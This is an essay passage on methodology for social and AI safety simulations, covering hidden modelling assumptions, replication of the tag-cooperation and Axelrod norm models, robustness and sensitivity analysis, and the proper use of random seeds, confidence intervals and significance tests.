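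In small games, researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the best response exactly, as *Modular Discovery* does with linear programming. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time earns zero on average against every opponent, which can be proved with a line of algebra. Timbers and colleagues found that their learned approximation came close to the exact answer in small games. In large games, they had to rely on the approximation, which learned to exploit a version of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

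Realistic network simulations are also so large that *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes calculating an exact best response in them as intractable. It instead uses an approximate best response, which is the attacker or defender produced once training settles or reaches a fixed number of steps.

One common method uses many such approximations. As Lanier and colleagues describe it, researchers start with a few attackers and defenders and estimate how each attacker would fare against each defender. They calculate an equilibrium mixture for each side, train a new attacker and a new defender to do well against the other side's mixture, and add them to the pools. They repeat this until neither new agent improves on what its side already has. The final defence has faced far more varied opposition than a single script, but the training may still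 have missed a better attack.

Even an exact best response would be exact only for the simulator. A real adversary may have options that the simulator leaves out, so the true worst case could be worse than the simulated one. A real adversary may also have fewer opportunities to learn. Masukawa and colleagues' attackers could practise repeatedly against a frozen copy of their target, while an intruder in a real network might reveal itself on the first attempt.

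## Hidden assumptions and robustness checks: lessons from social simulation

A trained attacker can look for weaknesses only within a simulator's rules, and researchers write some of those rules without much thought. Social scientists ran into this problem long before AI safety researchers took up simulation. When they rebuilt well-known models and changed a few details, some of the results disappeared. In one case, the result depended a good deal on how the program handled ties between two agents' scores.

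### Errors and artefacts

Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, distinguish errors from artefacts as two ways modellers misunderstand their own simulations. An error occurs when a model differs from what its developer thinks it is. For example, a programmer may mean to loop through every agent but write code that skips some.

Whether something is an error depends on what the developer intended. On most computers, 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero because of how they store fractions. This is an error if the developer wanted ordinary arithmetic, but not if they wanted the computer's floating-point arithmetic.

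An artefact arises when the developer knows what is in the model but is wrong about which part produces the result. Galán and colleagues separate core assumptions, which the developer considers important to the model's purpose, from accessory assumptions, which are there only so that the program can run. A theory of segregation doesn't specify the shape of a plot of land, but the program has to put its agents somewhere, so the modeller picks a grid of squares, which is an accessory assumption. If the result disappears on a grid of hexagons, it was an artefact of the squares. Once someone discovers the connection, the result is no longer an artefact, because nobody misunderstands its cause.

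Errors and artefacts tend to enter at different stages. In Galán and colleagues' scheme, one person describes the system in words, a modeller turns the description into exact rules, a computer scientist adapts the rules so that a computer can run them, and a programmer writes the code. Often the same person does all four jobs. The modeller and the computer scientist can introduce artefacts because they have to fill gaps in what they receive, while the programmer only translates and so can introduce only errors.

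Academic papers usually describe the modeller's rules, but the numbers come from the program, so a reader may have no way to see the assumption that matters. Checking the code for bugs won't reveal it either, because the code does what its author intended.

### Donors who could not refuse

People often explain cooperation between unrelated individuals by reciprocity, meaning that those who help can expect help in return. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, proposed a simpler mechanism. Agents might cooperate by helping others who resemble them in some arbitrary way, without remembering past encounters.

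Their model has 100 agents. Each one has a tolerance and a tag, a number between 0 and 1 that others can see. In each generation, each agent meets three others at random and donates to those whose tags differ from its own by no more than its tolerance. A donation lowers the donor's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. Each agent then compares its score with that of another random agent, and if the other scored higher, a copy of the other replaces it. A new agent has a 10% chance of getting a fresh random tag and a 10% chance of a small change in tolerance, which can't fall below zero.

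Over 30,000 generations, the agents donated in 73.6% of encounters. This was surprising because agents that give less keep more for themselves, so we would expect them to take over.

In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) rebuilt the model from its published description. Their version matched the original when agents had three or more encounters per generation, but with two encounters its donation rate was 42.6%, versus 4.3% in the original. A second rebuilt version agreed with the first.

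The difference came from how the program handled ties between agents with equal scores, which the description didn't specify. If the program chooses between them at random, the donation rate with two encounters is 42.6%. If the agent whose place is at stake always keeps it, the rate is 4.4%, close to the published figure. Tie-breaking would not normally be part of a theory of cooperation, but here it changed the donation rate about tenfold.

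Edmonds and Hales then found a more serious problem in the words "no more than". The difference between two identical tags is zero, which is no more than any tolerance the model allows, so even the least tolerant agent has to donate to others with its own tag. Successful agents leave copies with the same tag, so the population fills up with agents that cannot refuse one another.

When Edmonds and Hales changed "no more than" to "less than", an agent with zero tolerance could refuse everyone. The donation rate fell from 73.6% to 0.0%, and it was also 0.0% at every other cost and number of encounters they tried.

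They ran two more tests to see whether similarity had any effect. With ties settled at random, they fixed every agent's tolerance at zero, so that agents donated only to others with identical tags. The donation rate rose slightly, from 73.7% to 75.3%. They then restored tolerance but added a tiny amount of noise whenever the program copied a tag, so that offspring closely resembled their parents without matching them exactly. The rate fell to 4.0%. If similarity had been producing the cooperation, the noise should have made little difference.

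Tolerance did matter under the original tie-breaking rule, where fixing it at zero stopped donations altogether. This is probably because nobody donates at the start, so all scores are equal. If tied agents keep their places, the program copies no tags, and identical tags have almost no chance of appearing.

Edmonds and Hales proposed a narrower conclusion, which begins "Compulsory donation to others who have identical heritable tags" and applies only where groups can copy themselves exactly. Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, had already objected that agents with the same tag had no choice but to donate. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002), replying under the same title, accepted that such agents always donated in their model but disputed the conclusion drawn from this. They reported that cooperation could also emerge among agents free to refuse, though how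 much depended on many factors.

One of those factors is the definition of a cheater. The table gives donation rates under four definitions. In the last column, agents interact only with their two nearest neighbours and mutations are a tenth as common.

| What a cheater can do | Original set-up | Two neighbours, fewer mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only agents with different tags | 73.8% | 91.8% |
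| Refuse everyone, by having a tolerance just below zero | 3.8% | 86.6% |
| Refuse everyone, through an inherited switch that can flip back | 1.6% | 15.7% |
| Refuse everyone, through an inherited switch that cannot flip back | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the original kind of cheater, the donation rate stays between 70% and 100% across twelve combinations of population size, number of encounters, cost, mutation rate and neighbourhood size, but with the last kind it is zero in all twelve. A researcher who varied only these parameters and kept the original definition of a cheater would have called the result robust.

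### A norm that lasted 100 generations

Robert Axelrod, one of the researchers behind the tag model, used a 1986 model to study whether a group can maintain a norm by punishing those who break it. Two members of Galán's team had earlier rebuilt this model and found that they could get the opposite of Axelrod's main result in several ways (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005, *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*).

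The model has 20 agents, each with a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness between 0 and 1. When an agent has a chance to cheat, the program draws a random probability that each of the others will see it. The agent cheats if this probability is lower than its boldness. Cheating earns it 3 points and takes 1 point from every other agent. Any agent that sees the cheating punishes the cheater with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. The cheater then loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After four rounds, the agents with especially high scores leave two copies each and those with especially low scores leave none.

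Punishing others lowers an agent's own score, so agents do better by leaving it to someone else, and the norm against cheating eventually collapses. Axelrod therefore added a metanorm, under which agents also punish those who see cheating and do not punish it. In five runs of 100 generations each, the norm took hold every time. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent cheating if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

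Galan and Izquierdo ran the metanorm model 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but later it usually collapsed. Axelrod had used five runs, but even 1,000 runs of 100 generations would have led to the same wrong conclusion. The starting conditions made no difference in the long run.

The norm is fragile because of the payoffs. Suppose every agent always punishes cheating it sees, and each of the other 19 agents has a probability S of seeing a particular act of cheating. The cheater gains 3 and the others lose 1 each, which puts it 4 ahead of each of them. On average, it then loses 19 × 9 × S = 171S in punishments, while each of the others loses 2S by punishing. Cheating therefore puts an agent ahead only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%.

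As a result, agents become so timid that cheating almost stops. Vengeful agents then have no advantage over forgiving ones, because there is nothing to punish, and vengefulness can drift downward by chance. When an agent does cheat, there may be too few punishers left for cheating to leave it worse off.

Galan and Izquierdo also changed several of the model's assumptions.

| Change | What happens to the norm |
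|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | Collapses much sooner |
| Punishment for failing to punish, and its cost, divided by ten | Collapses quickly and stays down |
| Gain from cheating raised from 3 to 10 | Lasts in almost all runs |
| Agents compared in random pairs, with the higher scorer copied | Collapses quickly, and almost certainly in the long run |

Under the original penalties, an agent could gain at most 3 in one round by cheating but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. Galan and Izquierdo consider their smaller penalties more realistic, since people may complain about a colleague who arrives late but seldom complain about those who let it pass.

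The third row is the strangest, because a greater temptation to cheat protects the norm. Agents cheat a little more often, so others regularly get the chance to punish both cheaters and agents who don't punish cheating. Vengefulness therefore remains useful and isn't lost through drift.

Ties matter in this model too. When nobody cheats, every agent has the same score, and Axelrod's description doesn't specify which agents then leave copies. Galan and Izquierdo warn that a different rule for ties can change the long-run results significantly.

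The model doesn't define how long a generation is, so 100 generations could be a short time or a long one. This weakens the objection that no real society keeps the same rules for a million generations, and with the smaller penalties the norm collapses quickly anyway. Galan and Izquierdo also stress that they aren't criticising Axelrod, since nobody had enough computing power in 1986 to do what they did.

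### Building a model again

Both discoveries began when someone rebuilt a published model. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making Models Match*, call this replication and list six things that can differ between the two versions: the time, the hardware, the programming language, the toolkit, the algorithms and the authors. They argue that replication may matter even more for simulations than for physical experiments, because it also tests whether the program matches its description.

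Researchers can use three standards to judge whether two versions of a model match. The strictest requires identical numbers, and a looser one requires statistically indistinguishable results. The loosest requires only the same relationships, such as an output that rises when a certain input rises. The two ways of breaking ties in the tag model would meet the loosest standard because donations rise with the number of encounters in both, even though the donation rates with two encounters are 4.4% and 42.6%.

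Wilensky and Rand describe their attempt to replicate Axelrod and Ross Hammond's model of ethnocentrism. Agents of four colours live on a grid and decide whether to help neighbours of their own colour and of other colours. In the original, 76% of agents ended up with the strategy of helping only their own colour, compared with 69% in the first replication.

Wilensky and Rand proved that the seemingly obvious cause made no difference. Neighbours acted simultaneously in the new version and took turns in the original, but each agent's total was the same once everyone had acted. Wilensky and Rand also discovered that the student who compared the versions had misread some variable names and treated counts of strategies as counts of interactions. So a replication has to check the outcome measures as well as the agents.

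Replication can reveal errors and gaps in a description, but a perfect copy repeats the original's assumptions. In a faithful copy of SWARM, charging agents for harm would again have no effect on toxicity, because the agents' scripts still wouldn't depend on payoffs. Testing whether a result depends on an assumption requires changing that assumption.

### Three ways to vary a model

Robustness analysis means changing a model to see which results survive. The biologist Richard Levins proposed in the 1960s that scientists study a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share a central assumption. If the models agree, their result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

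The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended the idea to measurements and other methods. He calls something robust if it stays the same when derived in several ways that are at least partly independent. He also warned of "illusory robustness", where the methods only appear independent.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg turned the idea into a procedure, which Houkes and Vaesen break into four steps in *Robust!*. Researchers find a behaviour that a group of models share, work out which common structure produces it, interpret that structure in real-world terms, and look for conditions under which the connection fails. The result is a conditional statement that, other things being equal, the behaviour will follow if the structure is present.

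Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, describe three kinds of variation.

- **Parameter robustness** concerns the model's numbers. Tripling the cost of a donation in the tag model, from 0.1 to 0.3, leaves the donation rate almost unchanged at 73.5%.
- **Structural robustness** concerns its rules. Letting agents with identical tags refuse each other brings the rate down to zero.
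- **Representational robustness** concerns its form, for example when someone replaces a simulation with equations.

*A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* (2003) is an example of the last kind. It solves a simplified version of the tag model mathematically to explain why the number of tolerant agents rose and fell in the simulations. Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman worked in the other direction. They rebuilt a set of predator-prey equations as a simulation of individual animals and found that a principle first derived from the equations still held.

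Such successes are rare. Houkes and colleagues suggest that rebuilding a model in another form may be most useful when the new version fails to reproduce the result, because the failure can expose an assumption that everyone had overlooked. But rebuilding the tag model wouldn't expose the compulsory donations if the new version kept that rule.

### Changing one setting or all of them

Parameter checks are the easiest to run, but many researchers change one setting at a time. This can miss a reversal in the results that occurs only when two settings change together.

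The small market with learning sellers is an example. With a bar of k rounds, a seller of faulty items earns an average of 1/(k + 1) per round, while a seller of sound items earns 1 minus the production cost. Suppose the usual settings are a cost of 0.4 and a two-round bar.

| Cost of a sound item | Rounds barred | Average from sound items | Average from faulty items | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
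| 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 100% |

A researcher who changed one setting at a time would see only the first three rows and conclude that neither cost nor bar length matters. The problem gets worse as models gain more settings. With ten settings that can each be high or low, changing one at a time covers 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

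Global sensitivity analysis instead varies all the settings together, often by drawing many random combinations, and estimates how much of the variation in the output comes from each setting and from their interactions. If all four rows in the table are equally likely, the cost accounts for a third of the variance in the harm rate, the bar length for another third, and their interaction for the rest.

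Houkes and colleagues note that this kind of analysis has a broader purpose than robustness analysis, since it is used to find out how a model's inputs affect its output and which matter most. It still covers only the inputs that somebody made adjustable. In the tag model, varying cost, mutation rate and population size would never test the words "no more than". A programmer can turn a rule like this into a setting with two values, but first has to suspect that it matters.

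### A result that holds in a small region

An average over all settings can also hide a result that holds only in some of them. One such result is the Zollman effect. The philosopher Kevin Zollman reported in 2007 that scientists may reach the truth more reliably if they communicate less.

In Zollman's model, researchers choose between an old treatment that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time. They know the old treatment's success rate but not whether the new one is slightly better or worse. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of the treatment they prefer, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

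Researchers who use the old treatment learn nothing about the new one. If everyone shares results, the whole group can abandon the new treatment for good after a run of bad luck. If they form a ring and hear only from their two neighbours, some are more likely to keep testing it.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) compared rings with fully connected groups across many more settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

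This makes sense because misleading results become much rarer. If the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, 1,000 trials produce fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time. At 52.5%, this happens only about 5% of the time.

Larger groups benefit less from the ring too. With 100 researchers and the original treatments, fully connected groups reached the right answer in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds. Rings always reached it but took 1,977 rounds.

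Zollman had written that the ring did better than the fully connected group at any parameter setting. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse, but found no detectable difference across most of the range they tested. The order did reverse in a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, which changed how researchers behave by having them sometimes try the option they consider worse. The ring did better when they did this 5% of the time, and the fully connected group did better when they did it 35% of the time.

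Rosenstock and colleagues argue that a modelling result deserves more attention if it holds widely, or if we have good reason to think the real world lies in the region where it holds. We don't know which real communities resemble this model, so they think its narrowness should make us somewhat less confident that the effect is important. They also point out that scientists could avoid giving up too early without ignoring one another's results, either by exploring more or by demanding more data.

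### When every version shares the same mistake

A result that holds under every variation may still be wrong. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued that models of the same thing can't be independent in the way Levins needed. Competing models contradict one another, so at most one can be true. Their agreement may reflect only "something common among the frameworks" rather than anything about the world.

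Houkes and colleagues illustrate this with versions of Schelling's model that differ in how far agents can see across the grid. Even if a pattern appears at every distance, we can conclude that it appears in real cities only if we have reason to believe that one of these models is correct for them. If all the models misrepresent how people choose a home, their agreement doesn't support that conclusion.

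Houkes and Vaesen make a similar point about the choice of models to compare. A physicist might study many systems of weights and springs on a frictionless surface and find that they all move in a certain way. Studying more of these systems doesn't make the surface any more likely to be frictionless. The physicist could avoid depending on the choice of models by comparing every conceivable one, but nobody could finish doing that.

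Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, defend a more modest use of the method. As Houkes and colleagues explain this position, a researcher should vary the assumptions that seem suspicious, especially those made only to keep the mathematics manageable. If the result still holds, we have less reason to think it depends on those assumptions and can be more confident in it. This works only if the remaining assumptions are reasonably realistic, and showing that they are takes evidence from outside the model. Kuorikoski and colleagues describe the method as "coping with unavoidable falsity rather than finding the truth".

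Both sides seem to be right, and an invented example can show how much robustness might add. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model's core assumption is realistic and, independently, a 60% chance that its result isn't an artefact. If both are true, the model's claim about the world is correct. Otherwise, the reader gives the claim a 50% chance of being correct. The reader's overall probability for the claim is then 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5, or 59%.

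Even if thorough checks rule out every artefact, the probability rises only to 65%, because the reader still doubts the core assumption. If the researcher instead provides conclusive evidence for that assumption and runs no further checks, the probability rises to 80%.

### Searching for a reversal

In a scripted safety simulation, readers have most reason to doubt the definitions of the agent types, the payoffs, and the way agents respond to the rule under test. A robustness check should vary these assumptions, and the researcher should look for values that reverse the conclusion.

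Researchers can easily run a robustness check that could hardly fail. SWARM tested its scoring weights by comparing honest agents with adversarial ones, but almost any weights would have ranked the two groups in the same order. In the scripted version of the small market, changing the payoffs would never change the harm rate, because the scripts don't use payoffs.

In that market, three honest sellers each ship faulty items 5% of the time and a deceptive one does so 80% of the time. A better check starts with the main conclusions, which are that barring sellers for five rounds after a faulty item lowers the harm rate from 23.8% to 10.8% and total welfare from 7.3 to 5.6.

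The rule assumes that every faulty item is discovered, but a seller of the "deceptive" type would probably hide some of its faults. If a seller triggers the bar in a fraction f of the rounds in which it trades, it trades in 1/(1 + 5f) of all rounds. When every fault is discovered, harm falls because the honest sellers trade in 80% of rounds and the deceptive one in only 20%. The bar raises harm if the deceptive seller trades more often than the honest ones, which happens when its f is below 0.05. To get there, it would have to hide more than 15 of every 16 faults, or about 94%.

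Next, suppose honest sellers wait out the bar but the deceptive one sometimes returns at once under a new name. By the same calculation, the bar raises harm if the deceptive seller evades more than 94% of its bars. If it evades all of them, the harm rate is 27.1%.

These two changes have a larger effect together. If a deceptive seller either hides 80% of its faults or evades 80% of its bars, the harm rate is still 19.1%. If it does both, the harm rate is 24.8%, which is higher than with no bar.

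Changing the payoffs can reverse the conclusion about welfare. In the original market, a faulty item wastes the buyer's money but does no further damage. If each faulty item also does damage worth more than about 2.6, perhaps by injuring the buyer, the bar increases welfare.

| Assumption changed | Original conclusion | When it reverses |
|---|---|---|
| The deceptive seller hides faults | The bar lowers harm | It hides more than 94% of them |
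| The deceptive seller returns under new names | The bar lowers harm | It evades more than 94% of its bars |
| It does both equally often | The bar lowers harm | It does each more than 75% of the time |
| Faulty items do further damage | The bar lowers welfare | The damage exceeds about 2.6 per item |

Larger models need a computer search for reversals, similar to the way researchers have trained attackers to find weaknesses in a defence. A search that finds no reversal doesn't prove that none exists, just as a trained attacker may miss the worst attack.

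A result can still be useful after a reversal is found, since the settings that cause the reversal may be unrealistic. For example, a seller would struggle to hide 94% of its faults if buyers could see at once that an item was broken. But a seller might easily evade nearly every ban where opening a new account is free. The operator of a real marketplace could estimate how often sellers evade bans by checking how many new accounts share payment details with banned ones.

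## What repeated runs with different seeds show

Rerunning a simulation with a different seed tests only how much of a result was due to chance. Unlike a robustness check, it keeps the model's assumptions the same. Simulation papers still often present the number of runs as a sign that a result is strong. SWARM's home page lists findings in a table whose "Evidence" column has entries such as "180 runs" and "210 runs".

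### Three kinds of uncertainty

The audit that removes half of an economy's 20 deceptive agents leaves an average harm rate of 10%, but there are several reasons to doubt this number.

Repeated runs with different seeds show random variation within the model. A run of 100 rounds might give 9.7% or 10.4%. The average of five such runs will usually be within 0.25 percentage points of 10%, and the average of 1,000 runs within 0.02.

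There is also uncertainty about the parameters, the numbers the researcher chose. For example, if the audit removes only a tenth of the deceptive agents, the harm rate is 13.3%.

The model's structure is also uncertain. In the model, deceptive agents that escape the audit behave as before, but real ones might become more careful. If they caused harm as rarely as honest agents do, the harm rate would be 5%.

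More seeds reduce only the random variation, which was the smallest problem here. After 1,000 runs, the researcher would know the model's average almost exactly but still not know whether to expect 5% or 13%. More seeds also would not have revealed the tag model's compulsory donations or the later collapse of Axelrod's norm.

### Calculating the interval

Suppose n runs with different seeds give the results x₁ to xₙ, with an average of x̄. The sample standard deviation, s, describes how much the runs differ from one another:

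s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1))

The standard error, s/√n, describes how far the average is likely to be from the one that infinitely many runs would give. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual 95% interval as

x̄ ± t · s/√n

where t is a number from a standard table that gets smaller as n grows. If researchers repeated the whole exercise many times with new seeds, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true average. The formula works best when the results have roughly a bell-shaped distribution. For lopsided results, the textbook prefers the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the runs and looks at how much their averages vary.

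| Number of runs | Half-width of the interval, in sample standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 |
| 3 | 2.48 |
| 5 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.20 |

Aiersilan and Savitt used five seeds and reported each average with a standard deviation, not an interval. They calculated the standard deviation with the population formula, which divides by n instead of n − 1 and so gives a smaller number. With five seeds, multiplying that number by √(5/4), or about 1.118, gives the sample standard deviation.

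For example, the reported welfare is 262.14 ± 13.30 when agents face no penalty for the harm they do (ρ = 0). The sample standard deviation is 14.87, and 1.24 times this is about 18.5, so the interval runs from 243.7 to 280.6. Reading the ± 13.30 as a margin of error would understate the uncertainty.

Pass rates are even less certain. One SWARM scenario met its success criteria on three of five seeds (60%). Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 88%.

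### Using the same seeds twice

Researchers who want to compare two rules can run both on the same seeds and look at the difference for each seed. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, explain the benefit with the formula for the variance of a difference:

var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2cov(X, Y)

The covariance, cov(X, Y), is large when a seed that gives a high result under one rule also gives a high result under the other, so the luck largely cancels out when the two results are compared.

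Aiersilan and Savitt used the same five seeds for every setting. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.1 lowered average welfare by 33.0. If we treat the two sets of runs as unrelated, the interval for this fall is 33.0 ± 20.5. But each seed produces the same deals whatever the charge, so the fall for each seed is a tenth of its full charge. The published standard deviations let us calculate how much this charge varies between seeds, which narrows the interval to 33.0 ± 2.8. This is a more precise estimate of a result that was still stipulated.

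Shared seeds can also produce identical error bars, which are a sign that a setting may have changed nothing. Toxicity is 0.3150 ± 0.0062 at all six values of ρ. The table's 30 runs contain only five different toxicity histories, each copied six times. Pooling them as 30 independent runs would give a margin of ± 0.0023, when the correct one is ± 0.0086.

In most models, the pairing doesn't last. Klein and colleagues explain that a typical simulation takes all its random numbers from one sequence. If the small market bars its second seller for a round, the program no longer draws a number for that seller, so the third seller gets the number the second would have had, and every later draw shifts too. From then on, some of the difference between the two runs comes from the shifted numbers rather than from barring the seller. In disease models, this noise can make a vaccine appear to increase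 illness.

Klein and colleagues solve this by giving each kind of decision its own sequence of random numbers and each agent a fixed place in that sequence. A barred seller's number then goes unused. In some of their applications, this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

### Why significance tests mislead

Many papers then test whether a difference is statistically significant. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the rule had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

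In *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014) object that a modeller can "literally choose the desired p-value by setting the number of runs". Suppose a rule changes the harm rate by 0.1 percentage points, too little to matter, and the standard deviation between runs is 2 points. With enough runs, that difference would still be statistically significant.

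| Runs under each rule | Typical p-value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 |
| 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ |

More runs can make even a small difference statistically significant. Experimenters can do the same by adding subjects, but subjects cost money, while a simulation run may cost almost nothing. White and colleagues describe modellers who compared three formulas for how lobsters hunt in a model of lobsters, sea urchins and seaweed, with 8,000 runs for each formula. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵, but the modellers ignored it, looked at the results and concluded that the choice of formula hardly mattered.

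White and colleagues also object that the test is pointless because the modeller, having programmed the two versions differently, already knows the "no effect" hypothesis is false. This is overstated, because changing a setting doesn't always change the output, as SWARM's flat toxicity shows, and in a complicated model the modeller may not know in advance whether it will. But in SWARM's case, reading the scripts is a better way to find out than running a test.

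They recommend deciding beforehand how large a difference must be to matter, then reporting its size. They don't object to using statistical methods to find which factors account for most of the variation, or to compare simulated results with real data.

### An effect size of 11.30

Reporting an effect size doesn't always solve the problem. In SWARM's companion experiment with an adjustable acceptance threshold, Aiersilan and Savitt report a Cohen's d of 11.30 (p < 0.001). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect, so 11.30 looks overwhelming.

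Psychologists calculate d by dividing a difference in means by the natural variation between people, but in these simulations the variation comes from noise the modeller programmed in, such as the spread in honest agents' task progress. If the scripts were the only source of randomness, halving all their noise would roughly double d. Longer runs also increase d, even though the rule works no better. If the rounds are independent, quadrupling their number roughly quadruples a difference in total welfare but only doubles the standard deviation, so d doubles.

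In the main SWARM experiment, raising ρ from 0 to 1 lowered welfare by 329.65, with a standard deviation of about 14.3, so d is about 23. That is twice the reported 11.30, and the drop in welfare follows from the accounting rules alone. Aiersilan and Savitt also report percentage changes in toxicity and welfare, which are more informative because they at least describe how much the outcomes changed.

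### What more seeds can reveal

Extra runs are useful when a model does something its author couldn't have calculated, such as the rise in toxicity under SWARM's transaction tax. With a 30% tax, toxicity was 0.0195 higher than with none. Even if we ignore the shared seeds, the interval for this difference runs from about 0.007 to 0.032, so the increase is probably not due to chance. With a 10% tax, the increase was only 0.006, and the interval includes zero. Results for each seed might have settled whether this smaller increase is real, but the tables don't give them.

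Running a simulation with more seeds can also reveal rare disasters. If an economy collapses in a fraction q of runs, the chance of seeing at least one collapse in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If collapses happen in one run out of ten, five seeds give only a 41% chance of seeing one. It takes 29 seeds to raise this to 95%, and 299 if collapses happen in one run out of a hundred. An economy that never collapses in the sampled runs could still collapse in others. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), which uses 50 seeds, calculates that an event absent from all 50 could still have a probability of up to 7.1%.

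The average across runs may not resemble the outcome of any single run. In *The Complexities of Agent-Based Modeling Output Analysis*, Lee, Filatova and colleagues (2015) did 10,000 runs of a simple model in which red and blue populations share an environment that supports 200 individuals. The red population averaged 100.5, but in most runs it either died out or took over. A safety study with this pattern might report moderate harm when its simulated economy usually ends up either unharmed or ruined. Plotting every run would reveal the problem.

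Seeds help programmers find bugs. If one run out of 500 looks strange, they can replay it with the same seed and follow it step by step.

### How many runs to make

Lee and colleagues found that some published agent-based models used too few runs, some used a convenient number such as 100, and some used far too many. One method they describe is to keep adding runs until the ratio of the standard deviation to the average stops changing. In their example, the ratio is 0.42 after 10 runs, 0.28 after 500 and 0.21 after 1,000, where it stays, so 1,000 runs are enough. The method is unreliable when the average is close to zero, because the ratio then becomes very large.

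Power analysis starts from the smallest difference worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 15.7/d² runs under each rule, or slightly more when samples are small. Lee and colleagues get 64 runs for d = 0.5 and 18 for d = 1. The calculation comes from significance testing, but it is also a sensible way to avoid wasting runs on trivial differences.

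Under strict governance in SWARM, the sample standard deviation of toxicity is about 0.012. To detect a change of 0.01, say from 0.30 to 0.29, Aiersilan and Savitt would have needed about 22 seeds per setting, or fewer if runs with the same seed gave similar results across settings. The extra runs would have taken little computing, since the experiments ran on a laptop.

### What reinforcement learning learned about seeds

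Scripted agents follow the same rules under every seed, and only the random events in the run change. Seeds matter more when agents learn, because a new seed can also change the behavior they learn. The variation between training runs is then partly a result of the learning method, and researchers have to measure it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes two studies of how results vary between runs. In 2018, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained five leading algorithms on six simulated movement tasks, changing only the seed between runs. The learning curves from different seeds didn't overlap, so a lucky seed could make one algorithm look better than another. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues studied a set of Atari games on which researchers often compared algorithms using five runs per game. They found that such comparisons would make a worthless change look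 like an improvement more than half the time. Several well-known advances disappeared or reversed once they accounted for the uncertainty.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls reporting one seed "an anecdote" rather than evaluation. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, shows how much extra seeds reduce the uncertainty. Agents were trained with 20 seeds in each of eight environments. On average, the half-width of the 95% interval was about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The main results use ten seeds, which still leaves a half-width of about 30% on the hardest tasks.

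The problem now extends to language models trained with reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this work, reports a standard deviation between seeds of about 5 percentage points. At that level, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds for each version, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes about 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, but almost nobody runs that many seeds. *What Broke & Why* reports that most of its own 2-point gains also failed this standard.

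### One run is one observation

If 100 language-model agents each make 50 decisions in a simulation, the resulting 5,000 decisions are not independent observations. The agents react to one another, so an early quarrel or a persuasive speaker may affect all of them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating such decisions as independent. It recommends summarising each independent run with one number, such as its harm rate, and calculating the interval from those numbers.

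The error from treating agents in the same run as independent depends on how correlated they are. If the correlation between any two agents is r, then m agents provide as much information about the average as m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 agents provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether conversation changes agents that start as copies of the same model. In each run, eight copies spent 30 rounds discussing how to divide a budget. Before and after the discussion, they filled in a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. In each of two scenarios, their answers shifted about 0.18 points more per personality trait than those of copies that had received the same private instructions but held no discussion.

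The unit of analysis matters in one comparison from the second scenario, between copies that had instructions and a discussion and copies that had neither. Counting each agent separately gives a p-value of 0.002, while counting each run once gives 0.0545, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold.

The experiment is less conclusive about the effect of talking with others. Copies that spent the same 30 rounds writing alone showed about three quarters of the extra shift, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. The average shift also doesn't show how similar the agents in a run became. Still, treating the run as the unit of analysis is safer unless researchers have measured how correlated the agents within a run are.

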